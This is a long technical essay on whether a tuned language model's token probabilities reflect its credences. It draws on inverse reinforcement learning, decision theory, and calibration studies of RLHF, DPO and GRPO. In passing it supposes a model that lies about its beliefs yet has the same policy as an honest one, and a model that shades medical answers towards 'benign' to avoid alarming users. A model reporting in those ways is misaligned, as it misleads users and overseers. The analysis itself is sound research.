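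Economists have the same problem with people. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that try to infer people's preferences from their choices over time. They show that a softmax policy determines only the differences between Q-values in the same state. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions in each, the policy contains 20 free numbers, but explaining it requires 30 rewards and 270 numbers for the person's beliefs about which state follows each action.

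In the econometric version, the person always takes the best action, but which action is best depends partly on passing influences that the observer can't see. If these influences follow a Gumbel distribution, her choices look exactly like a softmax to the observer. On this account, a probability of 0.9 means that the action is best for her 90% of the time, not that she is unsure or likes variety.

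### What the reference model settles

Several different changes to the prior, the rewards or β leave the policy as it was, and they don't all matter equally.

| Change | Why the policy stays the same | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Double β and every reward | Only r/β affects the policy | The developer's record of β |
| Add 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt | The policy depends on differences within a prompt | An outside scale for comparing prompts |
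| Move reward from one token to another | The total for each response changes by the same constant | A record of when rewards arrived |
| Change the prior and adjust the reward to fit | The reward absorbs the change | The reference model |

The third change, which the last section illustrated with tokens A and B, is called potential-based shaping. It adds h(s′) − h(s) to each token's reward, where h is any function of the text so far that is zero for every finished response. Every response's total reward changes by the same amount, −h(prompt), so shaping is harmless as long as the model only writes text.

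The choice of split can matter once a tool or a user responds. The earlier assistant can answer from memory for a certain reward of 5, or call a tool that earns 10 if it works and 0 if it fails. If the tool works half the time, β = 1 and the priors are equal, the assistant picks each option half the time. A flat reward of 5 for making the call, whatever the tool returns, would lead to the same behaviour. If someone then repairs the tool so that it works 90% of the time, the best policy calls it with probability 0.98 under the original reward, but still with probability 0.5 under the flat reward.

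The flat reward includes a belief about the tool's reliability. Rawat and Rust show more generally that rewards explaining behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. An inferred reward can therefore contain beliefs even when it fits every observed choice.

If we know the reference model and β, we can calculate the implicit reward. If training reached its optimum, this reward matches the true reward up to per-prompt constants and shaping. The reference model is the prior used in the KL penalty, but knowing it doesn't establish whether that prior expresses credence.

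Suppose the model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 started at 0.6 after pretraining and reached 0.8 after supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training then contributed 0.41, 0.98 and 0.81 to its log-odds. Using the fine-tuned model as the reference assigns the first two amounts to the prior, but the 0.98 came from curated demonstrations, which may have taught the model facts, a style of answering, or both. The last 0.81 could also include evidence about the answer if the raters had checked it. Using the pretrained model as the reference removes the demonstrations from the prior, but that model's probabilities estimate what people write, which may be false. The choice of reference divides the log-odds by training stage, which does not separate belief from reward because both can enter at every stage.

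### When the agent's rationality is unknown

The argument so far assumes that the policy is optimal for its prior and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They want to infer human values from behavior that includes systematic mistakes. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers everything other than the reward function that determines the agent's behavior, including biases and false beliefs.

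Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy.

That planner is obviously contrived, so one might hope to rule it out by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They then consider three absurd explanations of an agent's behaviour:

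- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always returns the policy we observed.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, and it maximises its immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, and it minimises its immediate reward.

The simplest explanation of a policy consists of a planner and a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the absurd explanations. Each absurd explanation is therefore almost as short as the simplest one, so we can't rule it out by preferring simpler explanations.

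The same method reverses the agent's goals. If we negate the reward and have the planner undo the negation before planning, the policy stays the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the agent wants something or its opposite.

We can reverse beliefs in a similar way. In the forced yes-or-no case, suppose one model has a credence of 0.7 in yes and gets a reward of 1 for being right, while another has a credence of 0.3 in yes and gets a reward of 1 for being wrong. Both have an expected reward of 0.7 for answering "Yes", so they have the same best policy, although the first is honest and the second is lying.

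Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and because people disagree about which choices are rational. Even if the conjecture is false, the reasonable explanation is at best about as simple as the absurd ones. Their other results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code.

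"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that inferring human preferences requires normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observing the person in more environments can't replace these assumptions.

Language models are an easier case in one respect, because developers wrote the training procedure and so know a good deal about the planner. But they don't know exactly how far training fell short of its optimum. In the earlier example of gradient ascent without a KL penalty, two correct answers earned the same reward, yet the ratio of their probabilities rose from 2:1 to 5:1. Someone who assumed the policy was a KL-regularised optimum would wrongly infer that the more probable answer had earned β ln 2.5, or about 0.92β, more reward than the other.

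### Mixing probability with desirability

Even if an agent is fully rational and we know all its preferences, including those it never acts on, those preferences may not determine its credences. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much it would like to learn that they are true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by each one's probability given the proposition.

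Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, sets out a theorem by Ethan Bolker about what such a ranking leaves open. Put the zero of desirability at a proposition that is certain to be true, and choose some better proposition to have desirability 1. If prob and des fit the agent's preferences, then so do

prob_c(X) = prob(X) × (1 + c des(X))

des_c(X) = des(X) × (1 + c) / (1 + c des(X))

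for any number c that keeps 1 + c des(X) above zero by some margin for every X.

A traveller is waiting for a train that may be late and may be full. She thinks all four combinations are equally likely. The table applies the formulas with c = 0.5.

| What happens | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time, with a seat | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
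| On time, standing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.6 |
| Late, with a seat | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −1 |
| Late, standing | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −3 |

The first traveller has a credence of 0.50 that the train will be on time. The second has a credence of 0.69 but minds a late train much more. Both travellers rank every piece of news in the same order, including news such as "you will get a seat", which does not settle whether the train is late.

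This works because the new probability is the old one plus c times the product of the old probability and desirability. Both terms add across mutually exclusive possibilities, so the result still behaves as a probability. The product of the new probability and the new desirability is (1 + c) times the old product, so the desirability of a combined possibility is still the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of its parts. The new desirability rises whenever the old one does, which preserves the ranking.

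In this example c can be anything between −1 and 1, so the traveller's preferences fit any credence between 0.125 and 0.875 that the train will be on time. That range is wide, but far narrower than in the first table, where any prior would fit. It is narrower because we assumed we knew the traveller's complete preference ranking over propositions, which nobody has for a language model.

The probabilities become unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit, but Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons why agents should never have such preferences. He concludes instead that beliefs aren't just what a person's preferences reveal. A Buddhist who had extinguished all desire would be indifferent between all outcomes, so her preferences would fit every probability distribution, but she could still think that some events were unlikely.

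Finance deliberately uses probabilities that include desirability. Suppose investors think a boom and a slump are equally likely, but an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them in a slump. A contract that pays $1 in a slump should then cost twice as much as one that pays $1 in a boom. Holding both contracts guarantees $1, so with no interest their prices must add up to $1, which makes the slump contract about 67 cents and the boom contract about 33 cents.

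Traders call 0.67 and 0.33 risk-neutral probabilities and use them to price other contracts by averaging the payoffs as if investors didn't care about risk. These probabilities give the right prices, but 0.67 is not a forecast. Someone who saw only the prices couldn't tell whether investors thought a slump was likely or were especially afraid of one.

### What would separate them

All these results concern what we can infer from choices alone, or from preferences alone. Further information or assumptions can narrow the possibilities, sometimes to one.

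Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed, when serving, about how the direction of a serve affected their chance of winning the game. The researchers could treat the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

Correctness-only training can also make it possible to infer credence from the change in log-odds. In the earlier example with a perfect checker, β = 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.7, the tuned probability of claim A was 0.84. If the model's credence in A is q, the expected reward is q for asserting A and 1 − q for asserting the alternative, so training adds (2q − 1)/β to the log-odds of A. The log-odds rose by about 0.8, so q is about 0.7.

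The calculation depends heavily on β and on whether training reached the optimum. If we wrongly took β to be 1, the same numbers would give a credence of 0.9. Without a KL penalty, we couldn't do the calculation.

Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then recover rewards if they also know the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust give the example of readers of serial fiction, who can always stop reading, an action whose reward is set to zero.

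A language model that is only writing text automatically has rational expectations about the next state, because the current text and the added token fully determine the next text. But the credences at issue here are about whether claims are true. Assuming that these match the true frequencies would mean assuming that they are calibrated, which is part of what we want to find out.

Under the threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, a tester could measure a model's credence in its answer by raising the threshold t in small steps until the model switches to "I don't know". If the model's credence is q, answering has an expected score of (q − t)/(1 − t) and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should switch when t passes q.

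Other things can move the switching point. Suppose preference training left the model with a bias towards answering that is worth half a point. With a credence of 0.7, it would then switch at t = 0.8 and look more confident than it is. Multiplying all the announced points by 10 would reveal the bias, because the switching point would fall to 0.71, whereas a credence shouldn't depend on how many points are at stake. The test still assumes that the model chooses its actions to maximise the announced score.

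A point must also be worth the same whichever event it depends on. Joyce makes a similar objection to rival decision theories, which get unique probabilities only by assuming that, for any two events, there are options whose outcomes are exactly as desirable under one event as under the other. He finds this implausible for people. A tester can write such options down, but a model trained to avoid alarming users might still value a point for correctly saying "malignant" less than a point for correctly saying "benign". The stakes would then distort the result, just as the investors' fear of a slump distorts prices.

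Even so, varying the stakes seems to measure credence more directly than any other behavioural method, and testers can do it on a finished model without its reference model. Smolin and Wilder partly took this approach when they inferred one degree of belief from many different decisions about the same case.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider how raters' beliefs affect preference data. In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and each step costs 1. One clip shows the robot taking one step left, and another shows it taking two steps elsewhere. A rater who thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right may prefer the first clip. If the grid doesn't wrap around, a learner that treats this choice as a correct judgement of advantage will infer that there is a reward on the left.

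Another method scores a clip by the rewards collected in it plus the rater's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. Two clips that end in the same state have the same estimate, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards. The method provably recovers a reward function with the rater's true goals, provided that some reward function expresses those goals and that the rater imagines the future in a consistent way. It could keep raters' mistaken beliefs out of the reward used to train a model. We can't use it to learn the trained model's own credences unless the model is the one choosing between clips.

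Joyce adds a second ranking to Jeffrey's theory, which orders propositions by how confident the agent is in them. If this ranking satisfies certain axioms, exactly one probability function fits it, and the desirabilities then follow from the preferences. The first traveller is equally confident that the train will be on time and that it will be late, which rules out the version with a credence of 0.69.

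Asking a language model which of two claims is more likely helps to rank its credences only if training did not affect the replies or rewarded them for accuracy. The replies are also outputs of the tuned policy, and training may have rewarded some more than others.

Developers can save the reference model, β and the rewards they gave, then check whether the log-ratios match those rewards. A mismatch would show that training hadn't reached the optimum, which would make the credence calculation above unreliable. But these records can't show whether the pretrained model's probabilities were credences.

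The theorem about planners and rewards covers only what we can infer from a policy, so the network's internal states are a different kind of evidence. An internal state that tracked whether a claim was true, and stayed the same when the scoring changed, would be a good candidate for a credence. We would still have to decide what a state must do in the network to count as a belief.

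## What correctness-only rewards leave of a model's credences

When a model is rewarded only for correct answers, we know exactly what earned reward, which removes one unknown when we separate its credences from its preferences. The best policy is still far more certain than the evidence warrants, but if we know enough about the training, we can sometimes work back from its probabilities to how often each answer is right.

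### Three targets for one probability

Wagner and Abend distinguish three things that a model's output probabilities could match: how often a text occurs, how likely an event is, and which response is best. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model of text should give "heads" a probability equal to how often people write it, which may be higher than 60%. They cite a finding that models favour heads even when the prompt specifies a fair coin. A model that has to guess an unseen toss should answer "heads" every time. To convey the chance of heads, a model can write "60%", which Wagner and Abend call second-order prediction.

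The same split appears in questions about language. If 80% of writers continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a good model of text gives "are" a probability of 0.8. The same model should answer "are" with probability 1 when asked which word is most likely to come next. Wagner and Abend criticise an earlier study for treating a gap between these two numbers as a flaw in the model.

They make the same complaint about much of the research on overconfidence. They call it a "category error" to compare the probability a model puts on its answer with its accuracy, since a model trained to give the best answer should put nearly all its probability on one answer. In their May 2026 preprint, they call second-order prediction theoretically sound and allow a separately trained probability estimator as an alternative. *Position*, the abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning,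 goes further and calls second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method". They concede that the probabilities models write out are often poorly calibrated, but regard this as a flaw in current models that better training could fix.

The argument shows that a tuned model's token probability isn't a credence, at least when training has worked. But it doesn't rule out calculating a credence from that probability.

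### Working back from the policy

The last section worked back from a change in log-odds to a credence of 0.7. The same calculation extends to any number of answers, though this is a derivation for an ideal case, not an experimental result. If answer y is right for a fraction p(y) of many questions that the network can't tell apart, its average reward is p(y), and the optimum of KL-regularised training is

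π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y)/β) / Z.

Suppose "Yes" is right 70% of the time and "No" 30%, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β = 0.1. The gap of 0.4 in expected reward adds 0.4/0.1 = 4 to the log-odds of "Yes", so the policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018. Multiplying the difference between their policy-to-reference log-ratios by β recovers the gap of 0.4. Since the two answers' chances of being right add up to 1, they must be 0.7 and 0.3.

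With k possible answers, the same steps give

p(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + V, where V = [1 − β Σ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] / k.

| | Reference | Tuned | β × log-ratio | Plus V (0.6325) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.0675 | 0.70 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.018 | −0.3325 | 0.30 |

An answer can have many wordings. If the checker accepts all of them equally, the formula also holds for their total probability.

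The calculation needs the right β. If we assumed 0.3 instead of 0.1, "Yes" would come out at 1.1, and we would notice the mistake because a probability can't exceed 1. The calculation also needs the reference model's probabilities, though errors in them matter less when β is small. If we used 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" instead of the true 0.5 for each, "Yes" would come out at 0.63. The answers must also be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Otherwise the fractions don't add up to 1, and we can recover only the differences between them.

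The policy also must not have memorised the training answers. If it had, the right answer to each question would earn an average reward of 1, and the calculation would return 1 for every question. That would be accurate for the training set but uninformative about new questions.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the calculation returns how often the checker accepted an answer, which may differ from the model's credence before training. If the model started with a credence of 0.9 in "Yes" and "Yes" was right 70% of the time, the calculation returns 0.7. The result matches the model's credence only if that credence was already calibrated or training brought it into line with the checker's verdicts.

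The requirement that training reach its optimum is harder to meet when β is small. At β = 0.01, the log-odds of "Yes" should be 40, which leaves "No" with a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. Training works from sampled answers, and "No" would stop appearing in the samples long before its probability fell that low. If training stalls with "Yes" at 0.999, the formula returns 0.53. It would return the same figure for a question on which "Yes" was right 99% of the time, if training stalled at the same point. At β = 0, the information is lost even if training reaches its optimum, as in the forced yes-or-no case.

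### How GRPO changes the formula

Much correctness-only training uses Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and scores them. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely.

The KL term is often tiny or missing. Ma and colleagues set its coefficient to 0, so the recovery formula doesn't apply. But keeping the term doesn't guarantee that the formula applies. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derived the policies that GRPO would leave unchanged, ignoring a limit on step size. Each probability in these policies is still the reference probability times a factor that grows with the advantage, but the factor isn't an exponential of the reward, as the formula requires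 it to be.

GRPO departs from the exponential formula for two reasons. Its penalty behaves like KL(π_ref ‖ π), whereas the standard objective uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. When there are two answers with fixed rewards and the groups are large, a reward gap of 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 0.9. Vojnovic and Yun show that using the standard KL penalty and dropping the division restores the exponential formula.

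With a checker, the rewards for a single question are always 0 and 1, so the size of the lead survives only in the average over questions. Applying their stopping condition to the yes-or-no example, with large groups, gives

(2p − 1) √((1 − π)/π) = β (1 − π_ref/π),

where p is the fraction of questions for which "Yes" is right and π is its tuned probability. The table uses an even reference and β = 0.1.

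| How often "Yes" is right | Probability under standard KL penalty | Probability under GRPO | Result of applying the standard formula to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.881 | 0.947 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.9997 | 0.996 | 0.78 |

Compared with the standard objective, GRPO produces more extreme probabilities on close calls and less extreme ones on clear calls, so its probabilities distinguish less between the two. Someone who knew that GRPO had produced the policy could still solve the equation for p, but anyone who assumed the standard objective would estimate 78% for answers that are right 90% of the time.

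*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that the simplest policy-gradient method maximises the chance of a correct answer, while GRPO maximises something close to the arcsine of that chance's square root. The slope of this function is 1 at a 50% chance and about 5 at 99%, so GRPO still strongly favours raising the probability of answers that are already nearly certain. Without a KL term, both objectives are highest when the policy always gives the likelier answer to yes-or-no questions that the network can't tell apart. With more than two possible answers, the arcsine objective can favour a less certain policy. If three answers are right equally often, it is higher when the policy spreads its probability evenly across them than when it always gives the same one.

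Real training may also fall well short of either optimum. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites several studies in which training on outcomes mostly sharpened the base model's distribution, although other work reports genuine improvement. If training did nothing but sharpen, the log-ratios would depend only on the reference model's odds and would add no information about which answers the checker accepted.

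### One reasoning trace or many

Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so there are 12 ways", we should expect the probability of "12" as the final answer to be close to 1 at that point. This would also be true before reinforcement learning, because the preceding text nearly determines the answer.

Suppose we sample 100 traces for the same question, and 70 end in the answer 12 and 30 in the answer 15. The frequency of 12 is 0.7, even if the model was 99% certain of its final answer after every trace. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) connects these two numbers through the probability that the response will end in the model's most common answer, given the text written so far. This probability equals the frequency, 0.7, before the first token, and is 0 or 1 by the end of a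 response.

The frequency is therefore a better guide to the model's credence about the question. Training for correctness still raises it, because the exponential formula applies to each answer's total probability over all traces. In the earlier example, the tuned model's traces would end in "Yes" 98% of the time. To recover the original 0.7, we would have to estimate how often they end in "No", and there is about a 40% chance that none of 50 sampled traces would.

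Reasoning also undermines the formula's assumption that a single p(y) for each question describes the reward. Working through a problem can reveal which answer is right, so an answer's chance of being right depends on the trace that led to it.

### Confidence after GRPO on mathematics

Ma and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a version that doesn't produce a long separate reasoning trace. To isolate overconfidence, they used the positive calibration error (PCE), the expected calibration error (ECE) restricted to bins where average confidence exceeds accuracy. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In the paper's text, these figures are for AIME24, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but in the detailed results they are averages over five benchmarks.

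The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't separate correct responses from wrong ones at all. The averages here are recalculated from the results on the five benchmarks because two of the printed averages don't match those results.

| | AIME24, before | AIME24, after | Average of five, before | Average of five, after |
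|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 27.5 | 42.5 | 49.0 | 60.4 |
| ECE | 0.461 | 0.370 | 0.311 | 0.263 |
| PCE | 0.431 | 0.505 | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.750 | 0.736 | 0.776 | 0.749 |

The total calibration error (ECE) fell on all five benchmarks, while the PCE rose on all five. Ma and colleagues report the PCE because the ECE can fall just because accuracy improves. By their formula, the PCE adds up some of the terms of the ECE, so it can't be larger than the ECE, but after training the reported PCE is larger on every benchmark. They may have divided by the number of overconfident answers instead of all answers. Then the PCE could rise because the mildly overconfident bins had emptied, even if no bin became worse calibrated.

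The AUROC fell on four of the five benchmarks, but only slightly, and it stayed far above 0.5. So after training purely for correctness, the model's probabilities were too high but still contained much of the information about which responses were right.

The meaning of "confidence" here is less clear. The stated formula multiplies the probabilities of every token in the response. A 500-token solution with every token at 0.99 would have a confidence of 0.007, yet Ma and colleagues report that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. They may have averaged over tokens. Either way, the measure is about the wording of one response, not the probability of the final answer after a trace or the answer's frequency over many traces.

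They also offer a proof that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Training for accuracy shifts probability towards responses that tend to be correct. If these are also the more confident ones, average confidence rises, whereas calibration requires it to fall. However, the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target in the calibration term. Accuracy rises during training, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. This fits the fall in total calibration error.

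### Overconfidence about random outcomes

Correctness-only rewards make certainty optimal, so they would produce overconfidence even with a perfect training algorithm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO can also produce overconfidence when the reward favours honest probabilities. Their models output the probability of an event, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This reward is the negative of the log loss, so the best policy reports the true probability.

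One experiment used artificial data with 20 categories of question, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers. In place of a language model, it used a table of adjustable numbers that gave a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. The other experiment trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a pattern of activity in cells. The outcomes came from a large laboratory experiment that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

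Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with two algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other responses in the group as the baseline.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene experiment | AUROC, artificial data | AUROC, gene experiment |
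|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, the model trained with GRPO gave 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 0.5. All four algorithms were about equally accurate when any prediction above 0.5 counted as a "yes".

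A calculation shows why dividing by the standard deviation has this effect. Suppose the true rate is 0.7 and the model's reports cluster around 0.7. Moving a report from 0.70 to 0.71 gains about 0.014 if the event happens and loses about 0.034 if it doesn't. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, the gain and the loss are both about 0.01, so they cancel and the report stays at 0.70.

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group. The loss when the event doesn't happen is larger than the gain when it does, but the spread is larger by the same factor, so the division makes the gain and the loss equal in size. The gain occurs 70% of the time and the loss 30%, so the report moves up, and it keeps moving up past 0.8 and 0.9 until it reaches the highest value available. The division makes a reward for honest forecasting work like the forced yes-or-no case, where the result depends only on whether the chance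 is above one half.

The same cancellation occurs with the Brier score, which penalises the squared error of the reported probability, and Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in GRPO's advantages with that score. In the gene experiment, they tested GRPO at the stage of training that suited the other methods, although its performance on validation data had started to drop much earlier. The error they measured may therefore be larger than a developer would see after stopping training at the best point.

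The result means that we can't blame the reward alone for a GRPO-trained model's overconfidence. It also qualifies Wagner and Abend's recommendation, because asking a model to write out its probabilities gives honest ones only if the training algorithm preserves the incentive to be honest. Since these models wrote out their probabilities, the result doesn't measure what correctness-only training does to token probabilities.

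### Confidence from answer frequencies

Nakkiran and colleagues tested answer frequency as a measure of confidence in more than 650 experiments, on models from four families with up to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence in that group's answer, then checked how often the answer was right.

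Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, whatever their size. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. They had been through various kinds of post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness-only rewards.

On mathematics, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the rest. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, this happens because the model cannot predict its answer before it starts reasoning. Log loss can correct a mismatch between confidence and accuracy only if the network can estimate its own answer distribution from the question alone. To test this, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict that distribution without reasoning. The models whose add-ons predicted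 it best were also the best calibrated.

More recent methods use a different frequency, the share of a model's responses to a question that are correct. Ma and colleagues compute this share from the eight responses in each GRPO group and use it as part of the target for the confidence the model writes out. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) builds its targets from each question's success rate and the correctness of the individual response, and trains the model on them before reinforcement learning. Both methods need a checker, whereas agreement between answers can be measured without one. The estimate from eight responses is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.18 when the true success rate is 0.5.

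Another option is to train the distribution over answers directly. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewards a trace by the log-probability of its final answer under a target distribution, so the reward depends on how the model's answers should be spread and not only on whether one is right. This requires an estimate of the target distribution, which for a model's credences is what we are trying to find.

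For a model that has already been trained, one could learn a correction from questions with known answers, such as "when 95% of traces agree, the answer is right 80% of the time". This could work as long as the frequencies still differ between easy and hard questions, but the correction may not carry over to other questions. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on competition problems, so a correction learned on one set would have made the models' confidence less accurate on the other.

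## Token probabilities and stated confidence after preference training

Unlike training that rewards only correctness, preference training may reward a confident tone, a careful one or neither. Researchers have measured a tuned model's confidence by the probabilities of its answer tokens and by the number it writes when asked how sure it is, and the two measures often differ.

### The GPT-4 plots

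The best-known evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 questions from a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and recorded the probability of each of the letters A, B, C and D. It sorted the options into bins by probability and plotted how often those in each bin were correct. OpenAI describes the pretrained model as highly calibrated and says post-training hurt calibration significantly.

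One forum commenter warned against generalising from this, because calibration is always relative to a set of questions. If a test contained only the false claims in which an agent has more than 50% confidence, the agent would get every question wrong. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a more favourable result on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, against 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. But high accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be, since even complete certainty would be only 7 percentage points too high for a group of answers that are 93% correct.

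OpenAI's plots also compare only the start and end of training. Nakkiran and colleagues looked at the stages in between, using three versions of Mistral 7B: pretrained, supervised fine-tuned, and supervised fine-tuned followed by DPO. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. They attribute this to DPO's loss, which, unlike the loss used in the first two stages, is not a proper scoring rule. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) draws the same distinction on theoretical grounds, grouping PPO and GRPO with DPO, and proposes another round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning to restore reliable confidence.

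### Repair with one temperature

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), published eight months before the GPT-4 report, found that this loss of calibration could be largely reversible. The pretrained models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. In a quick side experiment, a version trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

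A temperature of 2.5 divides the log-odds between any two answers by 2.5, so a "Yes" with probability 0.98 drops to 0.83. The most probable answer to each question stays the same. If every question has two possible answers, the ranking of questions by the model's confidence also stays the same. With four options that ranking can shift a little, because it also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. If one temperature restores calibration, then RLHF preserved the order of the model's confidence and changed only its scale.

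A policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty would pass almost the same test, so passing it doesn't show that the tuned probabilities are still credences, only rescaled. In the earlier yes-or-no example with an even reference model and β = 0.1, the optimal log-odds of "Yes" are (2p − 1)/β, where p is how often "Yes" is right. The table divides these log-odds by 4.72, the temperature that gives exactly the right probability at p = 0.7.

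| How often "Yes" is right | Tuned probability | Probability at T = 4.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.881 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.982 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.9997 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.89 |

After the temperature adjustment, the probabilities are close to the right values except at the top, where they are too low. Most of the miscalibration would appear to be gone on a calibration plot. The temperature result therefore shows that the tuned probabilities retained information about which answers were likely to be right. It can't show whether they are credences pushed towards the extremes or the probabilities with which a reward-maximising policy chooses each answer.

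Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't remove. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that the size of the shift varies, so they trained an add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

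*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini's raw confidence was exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o's on 22.7%. Adjusting the temperature can't rank these tied questions. A fitted correction still kept GPT-4o's calibration error to 4.8% or less on every benchmark, because a correction can assign all the tied questions their average accuracy. The resulting confidence is calibrated but doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

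*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B was significantly overconfident and that further fine-tuning could fix this. But as developers fine-tune models further for performance, the models enter what the paper calls a "non-calibratable" regime. For models in this regime, the paper proposes adding a penalty for calibration error to the training loss.

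### Should the probability of "Yes" match belief?

After OpenAI announced GPT-4, commenters on an online forum argued about whether the second plot showed a fault. One thought it didn't. If a model gives answer A an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance, this commenter wanted it to say A every time, or better still "probably A". The commenter argued that a pretrained model outputs probabilities for what comes next, whereas a tuned model outputs probabilities for what to say and should put all of them on the best response. A tuned model that has to answer yes or no will then always give the more likely answer and look badly calibrated.

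A second commenter found it curious that RLHF doesn't amount to a proper scoring rule on factual questions. They argued that when the only permitted answers are yes and no, a good reward should depend only on the facts, so the probability of saying yes ought to match the probability that yes is correct. If they differ, either the tester has elicited the belief badly or the reward doesn't favour the truth. The commenter accepted that the gap might be harmless if one could recover the belief by asking for it, but still thought it would be nice to train the logits directly for calibration.

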